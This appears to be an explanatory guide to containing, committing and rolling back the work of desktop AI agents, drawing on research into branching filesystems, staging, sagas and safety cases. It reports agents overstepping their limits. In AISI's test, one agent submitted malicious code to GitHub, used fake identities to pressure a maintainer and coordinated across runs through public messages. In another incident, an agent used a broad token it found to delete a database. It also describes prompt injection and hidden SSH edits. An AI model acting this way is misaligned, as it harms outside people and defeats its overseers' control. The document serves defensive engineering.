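A frozen origin suits agents that work unattended. If three agents try to fix the same software bug overnight, nobody else needs to edit the files, and any version that passes the tests is acceptable. When quality varies, the first branch to finish may not be the best, so Wang and Zheng's software library can also wait for every branch and commit the one with the highest score.

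The same rule fails when the user keeps working. The original would be read-only from 10:00 to 10:20, so the word processor couldn't save the report. The user could be given a branch too, but if the agent commits first, BranchFS invalidates the user's branch, including the new introduction, and some programs using files in it may crash. If the user commits first, the agent's work is lost. Wang and Zheng plan to add merging, starting with branches that have changed different files.

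BranchFS also doesn't protect a file outside the branch if a symbolic link in a folder of scans gives the file's full path. The link leads to the real file, so the agent could change the original through it. A similar kind of link is the suspected cause of the 48,218 deletions described earlier.

Wang and Zheng have also proposed a Linux system call, branch(), that would manage a branch's programs as well as its files, but they haven't built it yet. Neither BranchFS nor the proposed call reverses what a branch does over the network.

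### What happened in AISI's July 2026 test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. The agents worked in virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems. AISI gave them internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse.

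In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 actions outside the scope of the test, directed at real people and organizations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a public open-source project on GitHub. It then created fake identities and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

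None of the agents tried to break out of its virtual machine. Their actions affected the outside world through the internet connection AISI had given them. Deleting the virtual machines could not have removed what the agent had left on GitHub, so AISI had to work with the company to clean it up.

The open network also connected runs that were supposed to be separate, as a shared shopping cart can connect two branches of a desktop. One agent left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

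The actions began on 25 July. AISI discovered them on the 28th, when its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour. It has since begun adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test. In a follow-up, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

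### Holding back external effects

Cutting a branch off from the network completely gives the best protection. In the example, this would work if the user downloaded the sales figures first. If the agent has to fetch them itself, the system can allow access only to the company website.

A list of permitted sites controls where the agent can go but not what it does there. The company website may also let the user change prices or message customers. In AISI's test, the malicious code could still have got through if the list had included GitHub, as many coding agents' lists would.

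Staging queues an action instead of performing it. When the agent sends an email, the system stores the message and tells the agent it has been queued, and the agent carries on. This doesn't work if the agent needs the real response. For example, it can't add a train booking number to a report until the railway issues one.

Staging is also harder for an agent that uses the screen, because the harness can't determine from a click's coordinates whether the click will land on "Send", and the browser encrypts the traffic that follows. It is more reliable to block email services in the branch and give the agent a separate tool for sending mail, which can put every message in the queue.

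The user's approval should cover one exact action. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) ties each approval to a particular action, destination and time window. Approval for an email should also cover its exact text and attachment. If the attachment changes after the user approves the email, the system has to ask again.

If the system crashes after sending an email but before recording that it did so, it might send the email again when it restarts. Services that support idempotency keys can prevent this kind of repetition. The key is a unique label attached to the request, and a service that receives the same label twice acts only once. Many payment services accept such keys, but ordinary email has no dependable equivalent. Cordon doesn't repeat an action it has already sent out unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. For an email, someone can check the sent folder to see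 whether it was sent.

Once an action has gone out, only compensation remains, such as cancelling a booking or sending a correction.

### Cordon's condition for a commit

Chen and colleagues introduced Cordon in June. It treats everything an agent does for one task as a transaction, a database term for a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Cordon applies the agent's file changes to a private copy and queues its external actions. It allows a commit only under this condition:

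commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, Cₜ) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

T is the transaction, E its external actions, W the files it has written and D the files it has deleted. Cₜ is the set of constraints in force at time t, which are the user's current intent, the authority the user has given the agent, and the system's policy. The transaction can be committed only if all of it satisfies the current constraints, all its external actions are still queued, and its file changes can still be reversed. The arrow means that a commit requires these conditions, but the system doesn't have to commit when they are met.

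Judging the whole task can reveal a problem that no single step shows. Chen et al. describe an agent that reads logs containing a secret key, summarizes them, and prepares a message to colleagues about a fault. Each step is reasonable, but the message could disclose the key. Cordon records that the message came from the summary and the summary from the logs, so it can stop the message even if the key has been reworded.

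Cordon also writes a list of all the changes before applying any of them. If the computer crashes halfway, Cordon compares the list with the files and either finishes the commit or undoes it. Without the list, a crash could leave some scans in their new folders and the rest in the old one.

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 risky tasks, such as tasks that led the agent to leak a secret or delete many files. An unprotected agent committed the harmful change in all 45. The researchers' versions of existing defences, including sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14 in time, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 before the commit.

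The researchers built the test around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the perfect score may not carry over to other risks. Cordon also detects only actions that pass through it, and it may not recognize a click on "Send" in a web page. It didn't lower the agent's scores on ordinary work, though. The agent scored 90.0 percent on a set of customer-service tasks with Cordon and 87.5 percent without it, and it solved every task in a set of command-line work either way.

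A change that Cordon stops may only be waiting for a reviewer's approval. In one version of the test, the reviewer approved all 45 requests. Cordon provides very little protection in that case, because it relies on a person who never refuses.

### Atomix and SagaLLM

Cordon holds back all external actions, but some are easier to perform at once and cancel later. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) chooses between these methods by type of action. It lets an agent make a refundable hotel booking immediately, because the agent may need the confirmation, and cancels the booking if the task fails. It holds an email until the commit.

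Before committing, Atomix closes the task's list of actions so nothing can be added late. It also waits for earlier work on the same files or accounts to finish. If that work has changed something the agent relied on, Atomix abandons the transaction so the agent can retry with current information.

Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, rely on compensation instead. They adapt the saga, a database method from 1987 that pairs every step T with a compensating step C. If the fourth step fails, the system runs the compensations for the first three in reverse:

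T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄ fails, C₃, C₂, C₁

In Chang and Geng's travel example, the agent books a flight to Berlin, a Berlin hotel, a train to Cologne and a Cologne hotel. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system cancels the train, the Berlin hotel and the flight, in that order. The user may still have to pay cancellation fees, and the airline and hotel have already seen the bookings. They tested SagaLLM on planning problems, such as coordinating a family dinner after a flight delay, so their results don't show how well real cancellations work.

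Mohammadi and colleagues compared several methods on tasks that failed, or that the system abandoned, around the time the agent sent a message. None of the messages should have gone out.

| Method | Messages wrongly sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensation, as in a saga | 400 |
| Return to a checkpoint and retry | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix with the message wrongly classified | 300 |

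Compensation did badly because nothing can unsend a message. Checkpoints leaked messages because the agent sent them again when it retried. In another test, where each tool call had a 30 percent chance of failing, checkpoints completed 16 of 30 tasks cleanly and Atomix completed 17. Checkpoints therefore recover the agent's work well, even though they control its messages poorly.

The last row is the most relevant to desktop agents. Atomix depends on someone classifying every action correctly, and a harness that treats all clicks alike will misclassify some of them.

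Atomix also can't release several irreversible actions as a single unit. If the first goes out and the second keeps failing, Atomix can only record what happened. So it makes sense to start with the action most likely to fail, for example by making a payment before sending the email that announces it.

### Cloud-synced folders

If Dropbox, iCloud or OneDrive syncs the folder of scans, deleting a file there is also an external effect. The syncing program deletes the file from the cloud, which removes it from the user's other devices and those of anyone who shares the folder. Zhong and colleagues' collection of incidents includes one in which an agent destroyed a user's iCloud documents.

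A fork makes this worse, because the branch gets its own copy of the syncing program, logged in to the same account. When that copy reconnects, it may upload the agent's deletions before anyone approves a commit, and the cloud service would then delete the files from the user's original desktop too. To prevent this, the system should close the syncing program in the branch and block its connection before the agent starts.

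Syncing on the original desktop should also be paused during the commit so that the user can check the folder before the changes spread to other devices. If the user finds a mistake later, the service's version history may help, as it did for Baude.

### Harmful changes and careless approval

A commit can copy harmful content from the branch to the user's desktop. A script that had almost no access in the branch can then run with all the user's permissions.

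Such changes are easy to miss in a list of commands. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an agent runs a routine-looking helper command that secretly adds data to the user's SSH settings. Zhong and colleagues describe a software build that reads the user's SSH key and changes command-line settings. An approval request would show only a normal build command. A list of changed files would show the new settings but wouldn't show that the build had read the key.

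The safest default is to accept changes only where the task called for them, which in the example means the folder and the report. The system should discard everything else, especially changes to startup programs, login settings and browser extensions, unless the user asks to keep it. New scripts, links and documents with macros need a closer look even inside the folder, since sorting scans should not produce any.

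Zhong and colleagues' filesystem, YoloFS, holds an agent's file changes until the user commits them. It also shows the agent what each command has changed. In eight of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes looked to the agents like part of the task, so only the user's review could catch them.

Rules about file locations will not detect a wrong sales figure or a misleading sentence that a prompt injection has put into the report, so the user has to compare the figures with the website and read the changed text.

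One review at the end also means fewer approval requests, which people often stop reading or turn off, as Zhong and colleagues point out. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required less user involvement than the agents' usual safeguards did, and the agents still completed 99 percent of the tasks.

But a single list of 600 moved files is no easier to read than 600 requests. Software can check most of it. Cordon stops a task that deletes more files than a set limit. This is useful but could also block legitimate tidying, because a moved file may look like a deletion and a new file. Comparing fingerprints of the files' contents solves this. If a missing file's contents still exist somewhere in the folder, the agent has only moved or renamed it, or deleted a duplicate. The user then needs to check only the files whose contents are gone.

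### Finishing the example

Suppose the folder held 640 files at 10:00 and the user chooses the branch sorted by client. In that branch, the agent has moved 600 files and deleted four it took for duplicates. It has also installed a program for reading text in scans, which added a line to the command-line settings.

| Item | Agent's change | User's change since 10:00 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 599 files | Moved to client folders | None | Accept |
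| One scan | Moved to a client folder | Renamed | Use the new folder and the user's name |
| Three duplicates | Deleted, with identical copies remaining | None | Accept |
| Signed contract | Deleted, with no identical copy | None | Keep the contract |
| New scan | None | Added at 10:12 | Keep |
| Report | New sales figures | New introduction | Combine |
| Text-reading program and settings | Added | None | Reject |

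The user saves and closes the report and pauses syncing. The system takes a snapshot of the desktop and applies the accepted changes. The folder should now contain 638 files: the original 640, minus three duplicates, plus the new scan. A different total means something has gone wrong.

The user then combines the two versions of the report and checks the sales figures against the website. The new introduction still gives last quarter's total, so the user corrects it. Once the folder and report look right, the user turns syncing back on.

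The email in the queue isn't ready to send, because the attached report is the agent's version, which lacks the new introduction. The system replaces it with the finished report and shows the user the recipient, text and attachment. After the user approves them, the system sends the email and records that it did. It then discards the branch sorted by date, along with the other email, and ends any website sessions that the agent opened for itself.

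If the user now notices that the message went to the wrong client, they can only send the report to the right client and ask the wrong one to delete it.

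## Rolling back after a mistake

Suppose the user gives the agent a second job at 14:00 and lets it work directly on the desktop. The agent has to update the price table in the report, email the table to a colleague and rename the scans. Before the agent starts, the system takes a full snapshot. At 14:10 the agent fills the table with last year's prices, and at 14:25 it sends the email. At 14:30 the user writes a new conclusion for the report. At 14:40 the user notices the wrong prices.

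Restoring the 14:00 snapshot would correct the table, but it would also delete the new conclusion, and the colleague would still have the wrong prices. A careful recovery takes eight steps:

1. Find out what the agent changed, and when.
2. Stop the agent and all its branches.
3. Save the present state, so that the user can undo the rollback.
4. Choose a snapshot from before the mistake.
5. Restore the files and program memory together, or repair only the damaged file if there is later work to keep.
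6. Check what the agent did outside the desktop.
7. Tell the agent what happened.
8. Let the agent resume.

### Stopping the agent and choosing a snapshot

The model may be in the middle of a reply when the user presses pause. If the harness carries out that reply after the rollback, the agent may click on something that is no longer there. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes TaskVM, an interface for supervising computer-use agents that prevents this with a counter. The counter goes up when the user pauses the agent and changes the task, and TaskVM discards any action the model proposed under an older number. It can't take back actions it has already carried out.

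Any branch the agent made after 14:10 also contains the wrong prices, so it has to stop too. The user should also pause file syncing, as during a commit.

The snapshot of the present state keeps the new conclusion safe if the rollback goes wrong. With OverlayFS, the system has to set aside the layers written since the 14:00 snapshot instead of deleting them.

The best snapshot to restore is usually the last one taken before the mistake, which can be much older than the last one taken before the user noticed it. *BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when its agent recognized an error, the cause was often several steps back, so going back a single step would not have removed it.

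Restarting a task from the beginning also has a drawback: the agent must repeat the steps it had already got right, and it can fail at any of them. *Lost in Recovery* (Bang, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared starting points for retries on 83 OSWorld tasks that an agent had failed. A model identified the step where each attempt first went wrong. The agent then tried again up to five times from different points: the start of the task, the step just before the error, a random earlier step, or a step chosen by a model. It did better from all three later points than from the start of the task, especially when it had only a few tries.

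### Keeping work done after the mistake

Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a text file. In some cases they made another edit after the agent's. They repeated each case with four versions of the file, and all four gave the same result.

| Later edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if nobody has changed it since | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original text back | Original text back | Original text back |
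| In another paragraph | Later edit erased | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, later edit kept |
| On the same line | Later edit erased | File left alone | File left alone |

In all eight cases with later work, restoring the whole file erased that work. The merge compares the file before and just after the agent's edit to find what the agent changed, then reverses only those changes in the current file. If someone has since edited the same line, the merge leaves the decision to a person.

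In the example, this would remove last year's prices and keep the new conclusion. It needs one snapshot from before the agent's edit and one from just after it, which is another reason to take a file snapshot after every turn that changes a file. As with committing a branch, a word-processor document needs its own comparison feature.

Undo commands can also destroy later work. The usual way to undo a commit (a saved version of a project) in Git is to go back one commit. When a colleague had made a commit after the agent's, the command undid the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place. Checking first that the latest commit was the agent's prevented this. When a merge had been in progress before the agent's commit, the same command restored the files but not Git's record of the unfinished merge.

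In tests with SQLite, a small database program, the agent created a table and someone then added a row to it. Deleting the table also deleted the row, but the database matched its original state exactly, so a check that only compares the restored data with the snapshot would report success.

SQLite's rollback command couldn't reverse a changed value because the agent's tool had already made the change permanent. A conditional update, such as one that changes a price from 45 back to 40 only if it is still 45, worked better. It kept later changes to other rows and did nothing if someone had already corrected the same row.

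These tests used small, artificial files and databases, and the edits never happened at the same time. If the user is still typing during a repair, the program could overwrite the result, so saving and closing the document first is safest.

### Getting back unsaved text in a browser

Without a snapshot of program memory, whether a half-written message in a browser tab can be recovered depends on how the page stores the text and how the user reopens it. Waghmare and Sufi typed drafts into five kinds of text box, closed the tab, and tried the browser's command for reopening it.

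| Text box | Chromium 158 | Firefox 160 | Safari 18.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, with no saving | Full draft | Full draft | Nothing |
| Saves for the current tab only | Full draft | Full draft | Nothing |
| Saves every edit on the computer | Full draft | Full draft | Full draft |
| Saved only the first edit | Full draft | Full draft | First edit |
| Rich text, with no saving | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

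The user should try this command before retyping the page's address, because reopening the address brought back the full draft only when the page had saved every edit. In Chromium and Firefox, restarting the browser also lost the plain drafts, and opening the page under a different browser profile lost every draft. A branch with an empty profile therefore can't recover a draft from the user's own browser.

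Waghmare and Sufi controlled Safari differently from the other two browsers, so the differences may not all come from the browsers. They also didn't test websites that save drafts on their own servers, as many email services do.

### Agents that repair their own mistakes

The agent could try to reverse the damage itself, by clicking Undo or retyping the old prices. Bang and colleagues tested how well agents do this on OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, a similar set of tasks for Windows. They took tasks that each agent had completed and had the same model deliberately make a mistake partway through, usually with a single action. The agent then had up to ten steps to recover.

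A screenshot can't show whether a hidden settings file has changed, so Bang and colleagues also replayed the remaining actions from the successful attempt. They counted a recovery only if those actions still completed the task and the screen closely matched the earlier one.

Agents rarely recovered without specific instructions. EvoCUA-32B, the strongest open model in the test, succeeded less than 1 percent of the time on average, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had limited success. Telling the agents to return to a particular earlier state raised their success rates by an average of 17.86 percentage points. Agents trained for computer use gained less, possibly because their training rewarded only moving forward.

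Better recovery did not always lead to more completed tasks. In another test, a model checked for errors during ordinary OSWorld tasks and signaled when the agent should go back.

| Model | Tasks solved without recovery | Tasks solved with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

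Each figure is the average of only two runs, and some varied by about four points, so the small gains could be chance. Newer models may recover better. But the two agents worst at recovering did worse overall, and Bang and colleagues found that failed recoveries could lead agents further off course.

Some agents also made new mistakes after a rollback that did not fully restore the desktop. One clicked an alignment button because the pointer was already over it, without first selecting the text. Another scrolled to find a font in a menu that was now hidden behind a terminal window. A full snapshot would have put the pointer and windows back where the agent expected them.

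BEAP-Agent goes back several steps by clicking through the interface. It tried this in 35.8 percent of OSWorld tasks, and 65.5 percent of its attempts succeeded, after an average of 2.72 steps. In Chrome, more than 80 percent succeeded. A model judged success from the screen, so it could have missed hidden changes. The agent solved 28.2 percent of all tasks, compared with 26.3 percent when it couldn't go back, a difference of about seven tasks. The models it used, GPT-4o and UI-TARS-1.5-7B, are now old.

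*PrecogUI* (2026) reports similar results for an agent that either navigates back or restores a saved state. Depending on the set of tasks, the agent needed to recover in 12.4 to 18.6 percent of attempts, and 69.7 to 73.1 percent of those resumed successfully. When navigation failed, the system restarted the task from its known starting state, which requires a snapshot on a user's desktop.

### Giving the agent a rollback tool

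An agent can also ask the harness to restore a snapshot instead of repairing the damage itself. Wu and colleagues, who built Crab, estimated the savings from two recorded Terminal-Bench runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded after several mistakes. They replaced each cleanup with a one-second rollback and left the rest of the run unchanged.

In one run, the agent starting a virtual machine spent 17 of its 52 steps on cleanup, including about three minutes on a program that wouldn't stop and was blocking a network port. With rollback, the run would have taken 307 seconds instead of 434, 29 percent less. In the other run, the agent sorted 17 documents with three faulty scripts before writing one that worked. Moving the files back each time used 36 percent of the tokens (the units of text a model processes) added during the run. Rollback would have saved those tokens but only 3 percent of the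 time, because the agent spent most of the run working out what had gone wrong.

These are best-case estimates, because they assume that the agent would have chosen the right snapshot every time. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents make that choice in live runs. When an agent is stuck, AgentRewind shows it a list of earlier points with a summary of what it did after each one. The agent picks a point, and AgentRewind restores both the conversation and the project files to it. The agent also writes a note about what it tried and what to do differently, which AgentRewind adds to the restored conversation. Without that note, the agent would have no memory of the failed attempt and might repeat it.

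Zhuang and colleagues tested AgentRewind on 82 engineering tasks with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. Rewinding completed more tasks than continuing from the damaged state or restarting with notes from earlier attempts. Having a second model block unsafe actions also did worse than rewinding, and with GPT-5.4 as the agent it did markedly worse than continuing. But an automatic checker told the agents the first requirement they had failed, and a user's desktop has no such checker to point out a wrong price. AgentRewind also restores only files and the conversation, so it wouldn't bring back an unsaved paragraph.

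Letting an agent roll back its own branch makes sense because it can only lose its own work there. On the user's desktop, the user should choose the snapshot, because the agent may not know which later changes matter. In both cases, the harness should perform the rollback.

*CUADebug* (2026) gives example instructions for an agent that is about to try again. They list the earlier steps, the failed approach and a better one. The agent must also check the screen for leftover effects of the failure and, if cleanup is needed, do only the minimum before retrying. In the example, the agent needs to know which price list is correct, that the colleague has already received an email, and that it must leave the new conclusion alone.

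The harness should take these facts from its own log. If a prompt injection caused the mistake, a note written by the agent could carry the attacker's instructions into the restored conversation.

### Five ways a restored agent can go wrong

Even if a system restores everything in a snapshot correctly, the agent can resume with false beliefs. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues describe five ways this happens. They ran 347 command-line, database and simulated household tasks with each of five products, for a total of 1,735 runs. In each run, they restored a randomly chosen saved point and used AI agents to look for the five failures, several of which could occur in the same run.

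| Failure | Example on the desktop | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| The snapshot leaves out something the task needs | The scans return, but the database loses records it held only in memory | 67.2% |
| The restored parts come from different moments | The conversation records that the agent checked the report, but the restored report is an older one | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A restored mailing list still includes someone who has left the company | 11.4% |
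| The agent repeats a step with a different result | It writes a new email, but the user's approval of the old one still counts | 67.7% |
| The rollback erases the record of an external effect | The agent sends the price table to the colleague again | 2.3% |

Wu, Li and colleagues counted a failure if it affected something that could change the task's outcome, so these rates don't measure actual harm. However, they turned a sample of 30 failures into attacks, and all 30 succeeded. The 2.3 percent figure is probably too low for office work, because few of the test tasks involved sending messages or making payments.

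E2B, whose snapshots include running programs, had no cases of missing or mismatched state. All the mismatches came from Hermes and Cline, which can restore files and conversations to different points. But even with E2B, about half the runs took a different course when the agent repeated its steps. A complete snapshot can't prevent this because a model may answer the same request differently each time.

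The remedy is to discard any approval or test result from after the snapshot and get a new one. Otherwise, an agent could repeat a check until it happened to pass. Precise instructions also help, as Wu, Li and colleagues found that agents took different courses when their saved state left out the order of steps, the conditions for success or details of the environment.

Restoring an agent's saved state can also change what phrases in it refer to. The researchers found 1,357 phrases in the agents' saved state whose meaning depended on circumstances outside it, most often "now". If a conversation restored on Tuesday tells the agent to use "today's prices", the agent will use Tuesday's, even if the user meant Monday's. The harness should record the actual date and file version, and check any outside facts again before the agent resumes.

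### Repeated actions and revived approvals

If an agent crashes after sending an email but before recording it, it can send the email twice. If it records the email first, a crash can leave a record of an email it never sent. Wu, Li and colleagues tested both orders on 96 payments, messages and other lasting actions, each with a failure between the action and the record. After recovery, the agent wrongly repeated or skipped 90 of the actions when it acted first and 93 when it recorded first.

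An idempotency key, a label that keeps a service from acting twice on one request, doesn't help if the model makes up the label. In *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an agent transferred money through a simulated bank that rejected repeated labels. After a crash and a restore, the agent retried the transfer with a new label, so the bank treated it as a new payment. This happened in all 10 restored runs and in none of the 10 runs without a restore. The test used only one small model, Qwen3-32B, but any model that writes its own labels could do the same.

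The harness should therefore create the label and store it outside the snapshot. It also has to recognize when a new request repeats an old one, even if the wording has changed. Zheng and colleagues propose logging irreversible actions and, after a restore, using a model to compare each new request with the log. If the request has the same purpose as a logged action, the agent gets the earlier response and the action isn't repeated. If something important has changed, such as the recipient, the system blocks the request until someone explicitly approves a new course. They hadn't built this system when they published the paper, and they acknowledge that the model could make mistakes.

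A rollback can also restore an approval that has already been used. Suppose a manager gives an agent a one-time code to delete one customer's records. The agent uses it, and someone then restores a snapshot from before the deletion. The agent now has the code again and no record of using it. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, a service that checked only whether the code was genuine accepted it again in both attempts, and could have let the agent delete another customer's records. A service that kept its own list of used codes rejected every reuse. The harness should also keep its record of used approvals outside the snapshot, and the user should approve the action again after a rollback.

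Zheng and colleagues found user reports of repeated actions in 12 agent products, including emails sent twice with CrewAI and repeated charges with n8n. None of the 12 guaranteed that an action would happen only once. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any kind of rollback, and even fewer could undo external effects.

Before the agent resumes, someone should compare the harness's log with the sent folder, recent orders and payments, shared calendars, and any website where the agent changed something. If the log doesn't show whether an action went through, the user should check with the service before trying again. The user may also have to log in to some sites again, since a rollback can restore expired tokens.

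### Showing what a rollback won't undo

A button labelled "Undo everything" would mislead the user in the example, because the colleague already has the email. Yang and colleagues designed TaskVM to show users what a rollback can't undo. It labels each action as reversible, compensatable or irreversible. Before a rollback, it lists the steps it can restore and marks the effects that will remain. Items it can't restore get a locked badge with an explanation.

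TaskVM also shows side by side what the user wants to change, what must stay the same, and what the applications currently display. A separate model checks new screenshots before TaskVM reports that a task is finished. This check can confirm that a booking page shows a cancellation, but not that the airline has issued the refund.

TaskVM reverses actions by clicking through the applications, or compensates for them, for example by sending a cancellation message. It doesn't use desktop snapshots. In automated tests, it restored the earlier state in four of six trials. Two ordinary agents, which had no restore command, failed in all eight of their trials. TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long overall as the simpler ordinary agent.

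Yang and colleagues also asked 37 people to supervise an agent with TaskVM and with an ordinary chat window. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM, 17 times in total, compared with two people and four times in the chat. Participants rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with the chat. But their own corrections at the end of a task were no more accurate with TaskVM, as 18 of 35 were right with each interface. The agent's actions were recordings, so the study doesn't show whether real recoveries would work.

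A rollback screen should also list the later work that will disappear. In the example, the screen could show:

| What happens | Items |
|---|---|
| Returns to its 14:00 state | The price table and the names of the scans |
| Disappears unless the user merges it | The conclusion written at 14:30 |
| Stays as it is | The email sent to the colleague at 14:25 |
| Needs checking | The login to the company website |

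With this list, the user can see that a full rollback would do more harm than good. They repair only the price table, keep the conclusion, and send the colleague a correction. The scans can keep their new names, which were correct.

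## Testing the setup and stating what it guarantees

Before giving an agent access to the only copy of a signed contract, the user needs to know what the setup guarantees and how well anyone has checked it. Engineers in dangerous industries set this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies.

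### Claim, argument and evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the agent can't delete the snapshots". The evidence is a set of facts, such as the results of a script that tried to delete them from the agent's account and failed. The argument connects the evidence to the claim, for example by stating that the script had every credential the agent could find. If the tester overlooked a token in an old settings file, the test result is still correct, but it no longer supports the claim.

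The claim "No agent action can permanently destroy a file in the user's workspace" is too broad to defend because it has no time limit and covers files that no snapshot recorded. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026) recommend in *AI Sandboxes* stating the test environment, the assumptions, the actions tried and the remaining uncertainty. A test result then applies to real use only as far as those assumptions justify.

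Suppose the agent works in a branch inside a virtual machine. Before each commit, the system takes a snapshot of the user's files and copies it to a store on another computer. A defensible claim would be:

> If a file was in the workspace at the last snapshot before a commit, the user can restore its exact contents for 90 days, whatever the agent did.

The argument is that this follows from four conditions:

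1. The agent can change the user's files only through a commit.
2. No commit starts until a complete snapshot is in the store.
3. The agent can't alter or delete anything in the store.
4. A restore returns the exact contents of every file.

These conditions rest on assumptions:

- The virtual machine has no flaw through which the agent can escape.
- No shared folder, link or syncing program connects the branch to the original files.
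- The snapshot includes every folder the user counts as part of the workspace.
- The agent can't change the harness or the snapshot program.
- The agent can't read any credential for the store.
- Nobody with access to the store deletes the snapshots by mistake or at the agent's suggestion.
- The store's disks work, and the user still has the encryption key.
- Someone notices the loss within 90 days.
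- The software and settings are the same as in the tests.
- There is no other way to lose a file.

The last assumption is the hardest to check. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) recommends stating openly when an argument assumes that every case has been thought of, and looking for evidence against that assumption. The worked safety case in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) has a table of defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail, and marks one as unresolved: an AI may act faster than its overseers can respond. The desktop case also has an unresolved defeater, since a user short of disk space might delete the snapshots.

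Singh and colleagues rate the evidence for each necessary part of a claim and give the whole claim the lowest of those ratings. If file restores work perfectly but nobody has tried to delete the snapshots, the claim is still unsupported, and more restore tests won't raise its rating.

### Six tests

A well-behaved agent could pass most of these tests by never trying anything harmful, so a script should perform the harmful actions instead, using the agent's permissions in a disposable workspace with dummy data.

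| Test | Pass condition | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Damage planted files and an unsaved document, then restore them | Every file matches its original fingerprint, and the unsaved text is back | A file is missing or different, or the document won't save |
| 2. Write markers in one branch and look for them elsewhere | No marker appears outside its own branch | A search finds one in another branch or on the user's desktop |
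| 3. Send emails and payments to a dummy server | None arrive before the commit, and each approved one arrives exactly once afterwards | The server counts an early, repeated or missing action |
| 4. Log in, fork the desktop and roll the branch back | The user's own desktop stays logged in after the next token renewal | The original desktop shows a login page |
| 5. Restore while every branch is running | The restore is correct and finishes within a set time | The computer runs out of memory, or programs don't respond |
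| 6. Try to delete the snapshots from the agent's account | Every attempt fails, and a restore still works | A snapshot disappears, changes or expires early |

The planted files should include a large scan, a file in a nested Btrfs subvolume and a database with records still in memory. The database shows whether the restored files and memory match. The tester keeps the fingerprints outside the workspace. Filling the disk so that the snapshot fails is also a useful test. When Waghmare and Sufi made the saved copy unavailable, their system withheld the agent's edit in every trial, which is the correct response.

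Markers are random strings, so a match can't be a coincidence. The script writes them to files, the clipboard, browser storage and a local database in one branch, then searches the other branches and any cloud folder. It should also write markers on the user's desktop after the fork and search the branches for them, because a branch must not receive what the user types after the fork.

In the mail and payment test, the tester redirects the branch's traffic to a server that accepts and records everything. The script should try the mail tool, a webmail "Send" button and the command line, and it should open a web address containing a fake password. Then the tester rolls back, retries, and crashes the system just after an email goes out. The results of this test and the login test support claims separate from the one about files.

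The login test has to run longer than a token lasts. A twenty-minute test of a Codex login would almost always pass, even if the login would fail once the token expired.

For the restore drill, the tester opens the usual programs in every branch and works in them until memory use reaches its end-of-task level. Crab's tests caused one crash per task, and a drill can add crashes during the save and the restore. The tester should also restore to a different computer with the original switched off, to check that the restore doesn't rely on a key stored on the original.

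The tests themselves should be checked by deliberately introducing the faults they are meant to catch. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (Wang and Qi, 2026) examined an AI judge that was supposed to give unbalanced training data a lower score. In its normal configuration, the judge gave 0.250 in all 40 runs, the same score it gave when the researchers removed every mention of imbalance from its instructions. It never reported an error. On a desktop, the tests can be checked by leaving one file out of a restore, copying a marker into the wrong branch, and sending the dummy server an email with the protection off. If a test still passes despite the fault it should detect, the test is broken.

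Ordinary benchmark scores can't replace these tests. Singh and colleagues point out that success with simulated tools is no evidence that permission limits will hold on real accounts. *Always-On Agents* proposes a test that scores both the quality of a system's answers and how well it changes and recovers stored information, but the test is so far only a pilot.

### Keeping snapshots outside the agent's authority

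Fuller accounts of the PocketOS deletion in April 2026 show how the agent reached the backups. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the explanation from Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. The token that the agent found on the user's computer covered the entire Railway account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project. The agent used it to request the deletion of a storage volume, and Railway's system deleted the volume immediately. If the request had been made on Railway's website, the deletion could have been undone for 48 hours.

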